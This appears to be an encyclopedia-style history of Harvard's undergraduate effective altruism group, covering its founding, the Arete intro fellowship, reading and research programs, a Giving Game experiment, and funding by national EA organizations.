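# Harvard College Effective Altruism's Intro Fellowships, Reading Groups and Retreats

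## What did Harvard's effective altruism group run, and how did it begin?

Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA) is an undergraduate group at Harvard University that introduces students to effective altruism and encourages them to act on it. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then acts on them. The name dates from late 2011. A member of the movement might give a tenth of her income to a charity that distributes malaria nets, after checking that nets save more lives per dollar than the alternatives, or choose a career on similar grounds. *The New Social Movement of our Generation*, a 2015 Harvard Political Review article by one of HCEA's organizers, lists the movement's priorities as global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of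 humanity's potential).

The group has gone by several names. In the fall of 2013 it was Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy, or HHIP. By March 2014 it was advertising talks as Harvard Effective Altruism, according to notices collected in *Effective Altruism*, a web page from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. The name "Harvard College Effective Altruism" came into use that year, and more recently the group has also called itself Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism.

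"Harvard EA" could mean either the College group or a separate university-wide group. In Harvard Effective Altruism's *PAF off to a good start* (2016), the university-wide group's co-founder described it as an organization for graduate students across the university. Cullen O'Keefe, its president in 2018, wrote in *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19* that it covered every Harvard school except the College. But Baron and Beal's *EA Boston 2018 Year in Review* described it as an umbrella group that also coordinated the undergraduates.

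HCEA runs four kinds of programs. The intro fellowship is an unpaid course of weekly readings and small-group discussions for newcomers, who apply to join. It usually lasts six to ten weeks and has been called the Arete Fellowship since 2018. Follow-on groups are reading or research programs for students who already know the basic ideas. One reads *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Another, advertised on Harvard Effective Altruism's website, puts Harvard and MIT students into small research teams with a mentor for eight weeks. The other two kinds are talks by outside speakers, mostly open to anyone, and weekend retreats. Nikola Jurkovic, the group's president in 2023, guessed that "between 20 and 50" students took part in its regular programming, with dozens more in the intro fellowships, according to *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, an investigation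 by Scott and Wall-Feng for the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson.

### A group of one

The fullest account of the group's early years comes from Ben Kuhn, a mathematics and computer science student who ran it for two years and then wrote up his lessons for students elsewhere. His account is candid, but he was describing his own work, and he warned that he had run only one group and that Harvard might differ from other places.

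He became president more or less by default. He told an interviewer, Pablo, that he met Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman, two local donors who gave away half their income, during the spring of his first year at Harvard. They put him in touch with the students then running HHIP, almost all of whom left after that spring. The organizer who wrote for the Harvard Political Review dated the group's founding to 2012 and said its activities then were occasional meet-ups to discuss EA ideas.

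Kuhn first tried to publicize the group by running a Giving Game at a table at the student activities fair. In a Giving Game, the organizers put up a dollar and a passer-by chooses which of three charities will get it. Most students walked past. When one stopped, Kuhn would admit that the idea sounded cheesy and explain that the group tried to work out the best ways to improve the world, and the student would make excuses. In three hours, he found one person who came to more than one meeting. Kuhn blamed his own embarrassment, saying that he thought the group sounded crazy and students could tell. He later had much more success in a dining hall, where he walked up to people holding out a dollar bill, which they took by reflex, and then asked whether they would like to donate it.

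The fair may have gone better than this suggests. In *Thoughts on outreach*, Kuhn credited a booth at the extracurriculars fair with finding two of the group's most dedicated members, both of whom had since joined its board, though he may have meant a different year's fair. Either way, the single returning student reflects only one afternoon and is poor evidence about tabling in general.

Kuhn thought the group's fortunes changed because a second person began helping him run it. Working alone, he would start organizing an event enthusiastically, run into problems, get demoralized and drop it. Toward the end of the first year John Sturm, a member who had come to some of the group's events, began organizing too, and became co-president. He took on half the work, often more, and kept going when Kuhn lost heart. By the time Kuhn finished, the group had grown from one member to a board of ten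 students, with "scores more" who regularly came to talks.

Kuhn recalled that the group held one-off talks and dinner discussions in this period. The organizers "dragooned" their friends into coming and wrote to dormitory mailing lists. They also tried a group version of the Giving Game, in which three organizers each read up on a charity and argued for it, and the students decided together where to send $50. The organizers never pressed students to give their own money, for fear of scaring them off. Kuhn's main regret was holding too few purely social events, which students kept requesting on feedback forms.

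### The philanthropy fellowship

Kuhn and Sturm first ran the "philanthropy fellowship", a speaker series with an application form, in the fall of 2013. It gave the group a steady membership.

They began by cold-emailing well-known people to ask for talks. Before recruiting fellows, they also found an anonymous donor who promised to match whatever the fellows raised for charity that term. At every event at the start of the year, they announced that students could apply to become fellows, who would attend a series of talks, have dinner with the speakers and run a fundraiser at the end. Kuhn recalled that by then they could already promise talks by the philosopher Peter Singer and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They posted an application with a few basic questions and a deadline, and publicized it widely. An organizer then held a short one-on-one interview with each applicant who looked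 like a good fit, to get to know them and explain the schedule and expected attendance.

The organizers accepted almost everyone who applied. They turned away a couple of people who plainly wanted only to promote their own charities, and Kuhn thought they had accepted everyone they interviewed. The first semester's fellows raised money for the three charities then ranked highest by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, while the spring fellows ran an experiment instead.

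Kuhn gave three explanations for why this worked. First, fellows could have dinner with Singer, which the organizers advertised heavily, while everyone else could only hear him speak. Second, he argued that people value membership more if a group seems hard to get into, "even if it isn't", so he kept an application process that made work for the organizers and excluded hardly anyone. Third, students are keen in September but overwhelmed with coursework by November, so the organizers asked them early on to promise to attend for the whole semester.

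Kuhn described all three as untested theories. The group never ran the fellowship without an application or without the dinners, so it had no comparison. In *Thoughts on outreach*, he also offered the rival explanation that the application helped by screening for students who already had some interest in EA. If that was the main effect, the fellowship did more to find interested students than to create interest. The commitment theory also fits poorly with the "substantial attrition" he reported, in the same essay, at the weekly meetings in both semesters. A core group came to nearly everything, but it was evidently much smaller than the intake. After the fall program ended, the organizers had little to offer the fellows except more talks, and they lost touch with many of them.

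The fellowship continued after Kuhn's presidency. The notice reproduced in Petrie-Flom Center's *Harvard Effective Altruism* (2014) invited undergraduates and graduate students to apply for a third round that September, with weekly dinners and another fundraiser. By the spring of 2015 places really were scarce, with 67 people applying for 24.

### Speakers

Kuhn was proudest of the speaker program. In his last year the group hosted more than ten speakers, and he said he had known few of them beforehand. About 20% of the people he and Sturm cold-emailed gave a talk. He used a program that returned unanswered emails to his inbox after a week, and people often replied to a second message. He admitted that the Harvard name helped. The thousands of dollars the organizers raised for speakers' fees also helped, and a supporter offered to cover the costs if their applications for university grants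 failed.

In the fall of 2013 they hosted the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who discussed whether institutional reform might do more good than the usual EA projects, as well as Singer, Tallinn and GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld. Existential risk was on the program from the start of the fellowship. The group's faculty adviser, Nir Eyal, reported on Tallinn's talk: Eyal (2013), in *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn highlights X-risk*, described an account of how Skype came about, followed by Tallinn's own route into the study of existential risk and a tongue-in-cheek "sermon" on the duties of people who develop technology. The undergraduates applauded at length. The next fall opened with Nick Bostrom on superintelligence, and the geneticist George Church came in October to discuss the risks of biotechnology, according to the listings in Petrie-Flom Center's *Existential Risk*. (The university-wide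 group, not HCEA, presented the philosopher Derek Parfit in April 2015.)

Kuhn doubted that famous speakers brought in members. Singer's talk overflowed a 350-seat room, but most of the audience seemed to have no interest in anything else the group did. Kuhn thought famous speakers helped indirectly, by making the fellowship look credible and giving the core members something to organize together. The organizer who wrote for the Harvard Political Review was more enthusiastic. When Singer returned on April 12, 2015, more than 1,500 people said they would come, and the group booked a second lecture hall for the overflow. The organizer called the movement at Harvard a success "by any measure", but cited mostly attendance and applications, the kind of evidence Kuhn had learned to discount.

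Hassenfeld, a frequent guest, returned in December 2015 to speak to a small audience about where to donate. The Harvard Crimson reported that he praised GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda, but estimated that some deworming programs were five to ten times as cost-effective. He then criticized the management and financial transparency of one of those deworming charities, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. A long question session followed. The event was probably a better introduction to how effective altruists compare charities than a talk to a large audience.

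### The Giving Game experiment

The spring 2014 fellows turned the Giving Game into a small randomized trial to find out which presentation of charities would attract the most interest in EA. Harvard Effective Altruism's *HEA's Spring 2014 research* (2014) is their original write-up. The fellows stood at the exit of Annenberg, Harvard's freshman dining hall, and asked students to give away a dollar on a laptop, which randomly assigned each student to one of three lists.

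The control list had three global-poverty charities: the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and GiveDirectly. A second list had the same charities, each with an extra line about cost-effectiveness. The "speculative" list kept the Against Malaria Foundation but replaced the other two with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk from AI, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. 80,000 Hours is a "meta" charity because it supports the EA movement instead of helping recipients directly. After the student had chosen, a member of the group asked why, briefly described the group, and invited the student to join its email list. The main outcome was whether the student left an email address.

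| List shown | Students | Joined the group's email list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global poverty | 58 | 36 (62.1%) |
| Global poverty, with cost-effectiveness | 59 | 28 (47.5%) |
| Speculative | 62 | 26 (41.9%) |

Students who saw the speculative list were about two-thirds as likely to sign up as those in the control group (relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.96; p = 0.03). Fewer students also signed up when the descriptions included the cost-effectiveness line, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The fellows acknowledged that the extra line also made the descriptions longer, so students may simply have got bored.

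The main result is only suggestive. The fellows ran four significance tests, including two on sign-ups for another organization's list, and a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests. The speculative list also changed two charities at once, so it is unclear whether the AI charity or the careers charity put people off. An email address is also a weak sign of interest, and Kuhn noted that few Giving Game players got further involved. Still, the group had some evidence that strangers were more receptive to malaria nets and deworming than to its more unusual causes, and the fellows said they would keep it in mind for future games.

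### After Kuhn

Ales Flidr, an economics student, succeeded Kuhn as co-president and set out to make HCEA what Flidr called "an established organization". By 2015 it had added a blog and reading groups on specialized topics, and in April it held its first Effective Altruism Week. The week opened with Singer's talk, followed by a panel on earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary), a lecture by the economist Daron Acemoglu, a screening of a film on existential risk and a competition for career coaching.

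In 2015, the university-wide group started the Philanthropy Advisory Fellowship, which was separate from the college group's Intro Fellowships despite the similar name. Teams of graduate students researched charities for large donors. The program took eight fellows in its first semester and 15 of 27 applicants in its second.

By 2018 some organizers had come to doubt the value of big introductory events. O'Keefe based his plans for the university-wide group partly on advice from Flidr and James Aung, an organizer at Oxford, to make one-on-one conversations the default activity. He worried that a broad "Intro to EA" talk would cover too many ideas for a newcomer to follow, in too little depth to convey them accurately. He wanted to concentrate on the few students who might choose their careers largely on the basis of EA. Holly Elmore, another organizer, objected that this seemed to turn EA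 into "a secret society", and recalled that both Harvard groups had been strongest when they did a lot in public. O'Keefe largely agreed with her about the value of public work but kept his priorities. Meanwhile, HCEA's undergraduates had begun running the Arete Fellowship, which kept the application and weekly meetings of Kuhn's program but replaced the famous dinner guests with a reading list.

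## How did the intro fellowship and the groups that followed it work?

By the spring of 2018 HCEA's fellowship, which grew out of Kuhn and Sturm's philanthropy fellowship, had no central organization and no orderly set of materials. That summer the board put one student, Stephen Casper, in charge as fellowship chair. He archived the old documents, renamed the program Arete after a Greek word for excellence and virtue, and wrote new materials from scratch. He included a detailed handover document so that later chairs and groups at other universities could use the materials without him.

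The new program was a nine-week cross between a reading group and a small seminar. Each week the fellows read for about an hour, filled out a short online form, and met for an hour's discussion over dinner. They also had socials, one-on-one conversations and a giving game, and each wrote a blog post. Casper thought that anyone who knew EA in general terms and was willing to learn the curriculum could lead a section (one of the fellowship's discussion groups), which made the program easy to repeat.

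By 2025 the course was shorter and no longer had homework. Harvard EA advertised seven Monday meetings for that fall, from 5 to 7 p.m. Fellows would spend about half of each meeting reading the assigned articles and most of the rest discussing them.

| | 2018–19 | Spring 2023 | Fall 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Reading | About an hour, at home | At home | About an hour, in the meeting |
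| Discussion | An hour, over dinner | About an hour | About an hour |
| Section | Size unknown | 4 fellows and 2 leaders at one meeting | 5–8 fellows and 1–2 leaders |

The weekly commitment hardly changed, because members still spent an hour reading and an hour talking, but reading during the session ensures that everyone has at least started the article before discussing it. Harvard EA's fellowship page gives no reason for the change, but organizers elsewhere made the same one. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main support organization for student groups, drafted a syllabus called *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, and the version for Hungary also splits a two-hour session between reading and discussion. EA NUS, the group at the National University of Singapore, used a version with two to two and a half hours of preparation for each session. Dropping homework probably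 reduces the required reading, since four of the readings that EA NUS required for its first session were optional in Hungary.

Students still have to apply to Arete, but it is unclear how selective the group is. According to the fellowship page, the program will "select a group of students" each semester. The page gives no criteria, and anyone who cannot make the meeting times can join in a later semester without reapplying. Vanderbilt EA (2020), which ran its own Arete Fellowship, told applicants that it judged their essays without seeing names or backgrounds, and sometimes broke ties by class year, diversity or demonstrated interest. Harvard may not have used the same rules. Careful scoring may not help, since EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship*, an index of organizers' posts, lists a 2021 analysis from Yale that, according to its title, found that application scores did not predict which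 fellows stayed engaged.

### What the fellows read

Scott and Wall-Feng give the topics for three of the seven weeks in the spring 2023 syllabus. Week two covered global health, week four animal welfare, and week five longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. The course also had a unit on AI, but its week is unknown. International development was another major topic and may have filled week three. Little is known about the first week or the end of the course.

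The week on animals began with the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests a person thinks matter. The syllabus gave the example of white Americans who failed to see slavery as the great moral issue of their time because they left Black people out of their circle. It then presented animals as a group that people neglect today. Scott and Wall-Feng pointed out that this was the syllabus's only mention of race and asked Will Nickols, one of the fellowship's two chairs, about it. Nickols replied that nobody meant to equate racial groups with animals. He said the idea was that the circle had widened over the generations and might well widen further.

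The AI unit's introduction began with the fairly modest claims that AI systems do not always do what their developers intend, and that they reproduce human biases, reach their goals in destructive ways and can be manipulated. A student could accept these claims without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

The best guide to a full set of readings is a course at Brown University. Nick Whitaker and Emma Abele, who ran the EA chapter there, expanded Casper's curriculum into a semester-long course for credit, with a calendar that fits the spring of 2020. The course was much longer than Arete and included ten guest speakers, a career analysis and a final project. Whitaker and Abele also chose some of the readings themselves, so the course is only a rough guide to what Harvard students read.

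The Brown course opened with the case for EA and then taught a set of tools. One was expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the answers. Whitaker used the example of deworming. GiveWell recommended two deworming charities while warning that the treatment might have a huge impact or almost none. Someone using expected value may still give to such a charity, because a modest chance of a very large benefit can outweigh a safer, smaller one. Whitaker asked the students whether they agreed with taking this kind of risk. He also asked them to imagine having $3,000, enough to save one life or to pay for operations that cure blindness, and to decide whether it would take ten, twenty or fifty cures to equal a life. He argued that anyone who chooses between a charity that saves lives and one that cures blindness has already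 made such a judgment, even if they haven't put a number on it.

A later session covered objections. The students read a summary of the philosopher Susan Wolf's argument that a life devoted entirely to morality would lack much of what makes a life good, along with a post on whether EA neglects systemic change. On AI risk, they read an article by Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who was very skeptical of the subject in 2015 but later took it seriously. Whitaker added that only a handful of people had worked on the problem ten years earlier, so even a student who found the danger implausible might be glad that a few people were working on it.

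When Whitaker and Abele taught the Arete material, students kept asking what consciousness, sentience and suffering were. The two therefore included a week on suffering in the new course, before it covered poverty and farm animals.

### An evening on global health

Scott and Wall-Feng asked to watch a section in the spring of 2023, and Nickols, an organizer, suggested the second week, when the topic was one of the movement's least controversial. Three fellows were there when the session began at 6 p.m. in a common room at Adams House, a Harvard dormitory, and a fourth arrived halfway through. The readings were two blog posts, a lecture by an Oxford professor, a TED talk and some charts of life expectancy. The discussion leaders, Nick Gabrieli and Jorge Guerra, asked the fellows to define each vocabulary term and react to it.

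One term was "counterfactual impact", the difference between what happens if you do something and what would have happened if you had not. The readings often illustrate it with a soup kitchen that already has plenty of volunteers. If you stay home, someone else serves the soup, and about as many people get fed. Your counterfactual impact is close to zero, however many bowls you fill, and you would do more good somewhere that is short of help.

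The fellows also had to define importance, tractability and neglectedness, the three things that effective altruists usually consider when choosing a problem to work on. Gabrieli asked what importance was, and two of the fellows looked at each other uncertainly. One of the readings tied the three together with what Scott and Wall-Feng called a "complicated-looking product of derivatives". The standard version of that product is simpler than it sounds:

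- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars spent

Importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollars spent

The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done by each extra dollar. (The derivatives come in because each ratio describes the effect of a small change.) Here is an example with two diseases and invented numbers:

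| Invented figures | Disease A | Disease B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy years gained by solving 1% of the problem | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more money | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Current spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of a 1% increase in spending | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Healthy years gained from that increase | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cost of one healthy year | $500 | $5,000 |

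The product for disease A is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.00001, or 0.002 healthy years per dollar. Disease B is ten times as important but already gets a hundred times as much money, so an extra dollar spent on disease A does ten times as much good.

The formula is true by definition, so people can only disagree about the numbers that go into it. Tractability is usually the hardest to estimate, because it requires forecasting what more money would achieve. People also use the word loosely. Scott and Wall-Feng, for example, explained tractability as the good that can be done relative to effort, which is closer to what the whole formula measures.

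The fellows asked whether a person's own interests should affect which problem they choose. They also asked about emergencies, when there is no time for careful calculation. The group discussed both questions without settling on an answer.

Near the end of the hour, Guerra listed GiveWell's top four charities and asked which one each fellow would support. Malaria Consortium, the first, could protect a child with preventive medicine for $7, and the Against Malaria Foundation could provide a net for about $5. Saving a life costs far more than either figure, because most of the children protected would have survived anyway. Nathanael Tjandra chose the fourth charity, which pays caregivers in Nigeria to have their babies vaccinated, reasoning that vaccines were useful to poor people everywhere. The third charity supplied vitamin A, and Claire Guo wondered whether it would be better to introduce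 vegetables rich in the vitamin. Kai Hostin agreed, preferring to teach people to fish than to hand them a fish.

None of these replies, as Scott and Wall-Feng reported them, used the framework the group had spent the hour learning. Many people share Guo and Hostin's intuitive preference for charity that promotes self-sufficiency. To test it, the fellows would have had to ask how much the vegetables would cost and how many children would eat them. It was only the second week, and the fellows were clearly thinking for themselves, but the session is weak evidence that an hour of reading and an hour of discussion change how students reason.

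### Who stayed

Of the 45 students in the fellowship in 2018–19, 43 finished it by Casper's count, and about half were still involved in the club the following summer, to varying degrees. He called the fellowship HCEA's main way of gaining members. Many of the spring applicants had heard about it from friends who had been fellows in the fall. Daniela Shuman, Nickols's co-chair, later guessed that the fellowship had around 40 fellows in the fall of 2022 alone, which would mean the intake per semester had roughly doubled.

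It is unclear how many meetings a fellow could miss and still count as having finished, so the 96% completion rate may not be as great an improvement on the "substantial attrition" of Kuhn's day as it looks.

The figure of one-half is harder to interpret. In 2022 an organizer at Tufts University, near Boston, estimated that only 2% to 10% of students who start an intro fellowship engage with EA afterwards. At that rate, between one and four of HCEA's 45 fellows would have stayed involved, compared with about 22 by Casper's estimate. The two estimates may count different things, so the gap doesn't mean that Harvard's program was five or more times as good. Casper counted involvement in a club "with varying degrees of activity", which could include someone who came to an occasional dinner. The Tufts organizer gave no data and did not define engagement, but may well have meant something more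 demanding. Casper was also writing in August 2019, only a few months after the spring fellows had finished, so many of them had had little time to drift away.

Even with a shared definition, neither figure would show the fellowship's effect. As with Kuhn's application process, the fellowship may partly have selected students who were already interested, and some of them would have joined the club without it. To measure the effect, an organizer would need a comparison group, such as similar applicants who did not get a place. The soup-kitchen argument applies here too, because the fellowship's value depends on how many people became involved who otherwise would not have.

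The individual cases are mixed. Shuman took the fellowship, "fell in love with the whole concept" and was running it a year later. Jōsh Mysoré, who finished in the fall of 2022, loved poetry but planned to study computer science and linguistics because he did not think poetry would do people any good. He had joined EA to challenge his humanist views, so his choice can't be attributed to the fellowship alone. Harold Klapper, who had also been through one of the group's fellowships, came away critical. He thought people who embrace a whole movement end up with bizarre answers, and recalled arguing at a Boston-area event about whether to kill all wild animals because their lives were bad.

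Organizers have criticized the intro fellowship format for years. The best-known complaint on EA Forum's index is Ashley Lin's *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* (2021), which drew 60 comments. One of Lin's main points was that the courses are too slow and dull for some of the students organizers most want. The Tufts organizer agreed, saying that about two in ten of their closest friends in EA would never have signed up for an intro fellowship or finished one. That sample is tiny and includes only people who found another way in.

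The Tufts organizer also objected that students treat the meetings like a class, debating the ideas, often in a classroom, without seeming to notice that the ideas might bear on their own lives. Scott and Wall-Feng had a similar impression of the evening at Adams House, which reminded them most of a class section. Some organizers concluded that weekend retreats would work better. But a class-like format is also familiar and easy to leave, which are advantages for a newcomer who is unsure about EA.

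### Copies on other campuses

By August 2019, after two semesters, groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford, the University of Houston, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Minerva had adopted the Arete program. HCEA had also worked with Yale's group, which had its own fellowship. At least seven more colleges in the United States and Canada planned to start chapters that fall.

Some groups copied Harvard's materials very closely. Vanderbilt's application form credited Harvard and included its guide to pronouncing "Arete". Columbia EA (2025) was still advertising an eight-week Arete Fellowship in fall 2025. MIT's group has dropped the name, but Impact MIT's *Future Fellowship* still uses the same wording as Harvard's page, offering "in-depth coaching, career connections, and unique opportunities to help others". The copying shows that the materials were convenient and that organizers liked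 them. It is not independent evidence that the course worked, since most of these groups adopted it before anyone could have known what became of the first fellows.

More recently Harvard has copied an idea from Yale, whose group ran an online intro fellowship for incoming first-year students in the summer of 2025, hoping to reach them before other clubs did. Bluhm (2026), in *College students*, urged other groups to do the same and reported that Harvard, Brown and MIT were testing the model in the summer of 2026. Princeton already had more than 130 sign-ups and had arranged 14 discussion groups, and a Yale organizer replied to Bluhm's post that Yale had received over 250 applications. Bluhm gave no numbers for Harvard and was writing in May, too early to say how any of the 2026 courses had gone. She also had a stake in the idea because, according to Matt Reardon, he and Bluhm founded an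 organization that funds and mentors EA organizers, and Harvard was on their list of target universities.

### After Arete

At the end of the fellowship in 2023, each fellow received a $10 gift card to donate to a charity, and a second one if they gave $10 of their own. The group had no central meetings, and Shuman told Scott and Wall-Feng that staying involved afterward meant joining whichever of the "side groups" interested you. Harvard EA's plan is for intro fellowships and socials to build interest, for research programs and career advice to then build skills, and for members to graduate committed to careers that fit EA principles.

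The Precipice Fellowship is the best documented of the reading programs. Harvard EA's *The Precipice Fellowship* describes the fall 2023 version, which Gabrieli led. Students met for two hours a week for seven weeks to discuss Toby Ord's book on existential risk and some supplementary material, including four works by Nick Bostrom. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) at one in ten over the next century, higher than from any other source. The first hour of each meeting was for reading and there was no homework, the same arrangement that Arete used in fall 2025. The fellowship's subject followed on from the intro fellowship, but the announcement did not ask for any earlier course, and anyone at Harvard who was interested in reducing existential risk could apply.

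Much less is known about the In-Depth EA Fellowship, or IDEA. *Intro to EA + Open House*, Harvard EA's notice for a September 2022 event, lists it among the programs students could ask about but doesn't give its length or readings. The University of Chicago's EA group has a program of the same name, which its *What does EA mean for you?* describes as a six-week sequel to the intro fellowship. Students there discuss what they morally value, how to account for the indirect effects of their actions, and how likely humans are to go extinct this century. Harvard's version may have been similar.

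In the Impact Research Initiative, the eight-week research program for Harvard and MIT students, teams of two or three undergraduates each write a paper of around ten pages, and the best paper wins $1,500. Volunteer mentors propose the research questions, meet their teams weekly and each give about 20 hours over the semester. Writing as the program's director in *Harvard MIT Impact Research Initiative mentor search*, Duckson said the papers should be "genuinely useful rather than purely educational" and suggested that mentors use the students to make progress on projects the mentors already had in mind. That is ambitious for eight weeks of part-time undergraduate work, although a well-chosen question could make it more realistic.

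The Impact Research Initiative lists twelve subject areas, including animal welfare, biosecurity, moral philosophy and relations between great powers. Four are about AI, counting "digital minds", the question of whether computer programs could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Organizers seem to have shared their materials here too. UChicago EA's *Impact Research Groups* advertises a seven-week program in nearly the same words, though it is unclear which group wrote them first.

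## How did national organizations shape the programs, and why did the group hold retreats?

Harvard students built most of HCEA's programs, from Kuhn and Sturm's philanthropy fellowship to Casper's Arete materials. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) provided advice, mentoring, money for events, and retreats for organizers. By 2023 most of the group's money came from larger EA organizations such as the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

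These organizations also saw the purpose of a student group as moving students through what organizers call a funnel. Students take the intro fellowship, and an organizer then meets the keenest fellows one-on-one. Some join a follow-on group, go to a retreat or a conference, and eventually change their career plans. CEA's 2024 targets for groups at top universities show roughly how much the funnel narrows. Each year, at least 50 students should finish the intro fellowship, 15 to 20 members should attend an EA conference, and at least eight new people should be taking "significant actions motivated by EA principles".

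HCEA's leaders described their aims similarly. Jurkovic told Scott and Wall-Feng that college students mostly can't give away a large part of their income, and Shuman said the group focused mainly on getting "high-potential individuals" into careers that address the problems effective altruists care about.

### Why Harvard got special attention

In 2021 Harvard was on CEA's list of "focus universities", which covered 19 student groups. These groups got extra calls with CEA's staff and took part in its pilot programs. CEA chose them mainly for their universities' record of producing influential graduates, such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to each group's own record and leaders, but it probably chose HCEA largely because of Harvard's reputation.

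That fall CEA launched the Campus Specialist program, which offered organizers at least two years' employment, with starting salaries of $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States. Each specialist would build a "Campus Centre" with an office and full-time staff, and CEA hoped to have at least a dozen by 2024. It is unclear whether Harvard ever had a specialist.

CEA's evidence for spending this much came largely from an Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people whom the foundation expected to have especially valuable careers from a longtermist perspective. Respondents divided credit among the things that had helped them have an impact. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received between 40% and 55% of the credit given to groups of any kind.

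However, EA groups received only a small part of the total credit. Bergal and Zabel, who explained Open Philanthropy's student funding in August 2022, reported that respondents gave EA groups 6–7% of the credit they gave to all EA and EA-adjacent sources. If the survey and the way of counting were the same, the four universities together got roughly 2–4%. The survey also covered only people whose careers Open Philanthropy already admired, and people are not very good at judging what they would have done without a club they joined as students.

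CEA valued each career so highly that its case didn't need the share to be large. It assumed that a Campus Centre would produce ten highly engaged alumni a year, each creating an extra $2 million of value annually for 40 years. With a steep 20% discount rate, that came to around $80 million for each year's alumni, or $8 million a person. CEA said the true figure would be several times lower, since some of these people would have found EA anyway. Even so, someone who believed anything close to this estimate would have little reason to worry about the cost of a weekend retreat.

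### Changing sponsors

The Campus Specialist program lasted less than a year. CEA closed it in 2022, along with the rest of its special support for focus universities, because the team had tried to serve new student groups, established ones and city groups at the same time. The team's head had spent so much time hiring that she had too little left to visit campuses, and weekly video calls for management had helped less than she expected. Organizers at focus universities rated CEA's services about 85% as valuable as the average service they received. In a January 2022 survey, full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford gave CEA's help an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for help from others. CEA noted that it had split its own services into finer categories, which may have lowered its average.

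Open Philanthropy took over with the University Organizer Fellowship, a grant program with no curriculum. It paid for organizers' time and group expenses at any university, and it was open to groups focused on AI safety or rationality as well as EA. Bergal and Zabel said they would not provide mentoring or retreats themselves but would refer organizers to others who did. They had offered funding to 47 of the first 78 organizers they evaluated.

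Zabel explained the pay with an example. She thought raising an organizer's wage from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. For an organizer working ten hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise would cost $4,500, so at those odds Open Philanthropy would be paying $90,000 for each additional very strong group. Zabel didn't claim to know that higher pay would have this effect, but she called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

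In the fall of 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1 million for 116 recipients, an average of about $27,000. Scott and Wall-Feng found three Harvard students among them, including Gabrieli, who led the Arete section they watched. Open Philanthropy (2024) put the program's total at about $5.9 million by April 2024. It listed Harvard among the places it had supported but gave no amounts by university.

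Student organizers disagreed about whether being paid made them work harder for their clubs. A former president of Columbia's EA group, who resigned in 2023, said he had received "an outrageous amount of money" and had not taken the job any more seriously because of it. Another organizer replied that being paid had at least doubled the time they gave to their club. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, reported from Open Philanthropy's surveys that stipends raised organizers' motivation and hours by a substantive but not enormous amount, and that organizers often said other students took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments. Open Philanthropy decided to stop offering stipends to undergraduates after December 31, 2024, and handed the funding of EA groups back to CEA.

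A commenter, Habryka, objected that a foundation wastes money if it passes up a cost-effective grant to look frugal. I think this overlooks that the organizers' main job was to interest other students in altruism, and a stipend that put those students off made the organizers less effective. But Rose called the decision difficult, and it hurt students who needed paid work. CEA (2024) said it would consider whether to pay part-time organizers in the future. In the meantime, its grants covered expenses such as snacks, banners and retreats, with set amounts for each.

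CEA had by then started giving top universities special attention again. Its new pilot program, announced in October 2024, covered 15 organizers at ten universities, including Harvard. CEA gave each organizer a mentor starting in July, held a planning retreat in Boston in August, and scheduled a November workshop on what to offer students after the intro fellowship. CEA's university staff, the equivalent of fewer than three full-time people, canceled their usual winter retreat for organizers and their summer internship to make time for the pilot and other work.

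The early results were good for the ten groups as a whole. Joris P, who ran the team, reported that applications to their intro fellowships averaged 32 per group in fall 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. CEA later published these totals for the pilot groups:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attendees at introductory events | 205 | 638 |
| Intro fellowship graduates | 113 | 235 |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 |

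If the pilot still had ten groups in 2025, they averaged about 24 graduates each, less than half of CEA's target of 50. Some of the growth came from groups that had been nearly or completely inactive. Two had received no applications in fall 2023, and CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* mentions several revivals, including Stanford's. CEA has not published separate figures for Harvard, which already had an established fellowship, so the averages may be a poor guide to HCEA.

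### An office in Harvard Square

The largest sums went to an office in Harvard Square. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $8,875,000 for CEA to lease and refurbish the space for five years. It would provide desks for about 50 people at EA organizations and related projects, which works out to $35,500 per desk per year. The office was separate from HCEA, though students from Harvard and other Boston-area schools would have had meeting rooms there. Jurkovic and Trevor Levin, a co-president of the university-wide group, had helped plan it as volunteers. The organizers thanked both in their announcement, *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office*.

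In *What should we call the Harvard EA office?* (2022), Levin argued against putting "EA" in the name because it would invite "hypocrisy charges" about a nice central office for people who were supposed to be altruists. He thought such critics were overlooking how a good office helps productivity.

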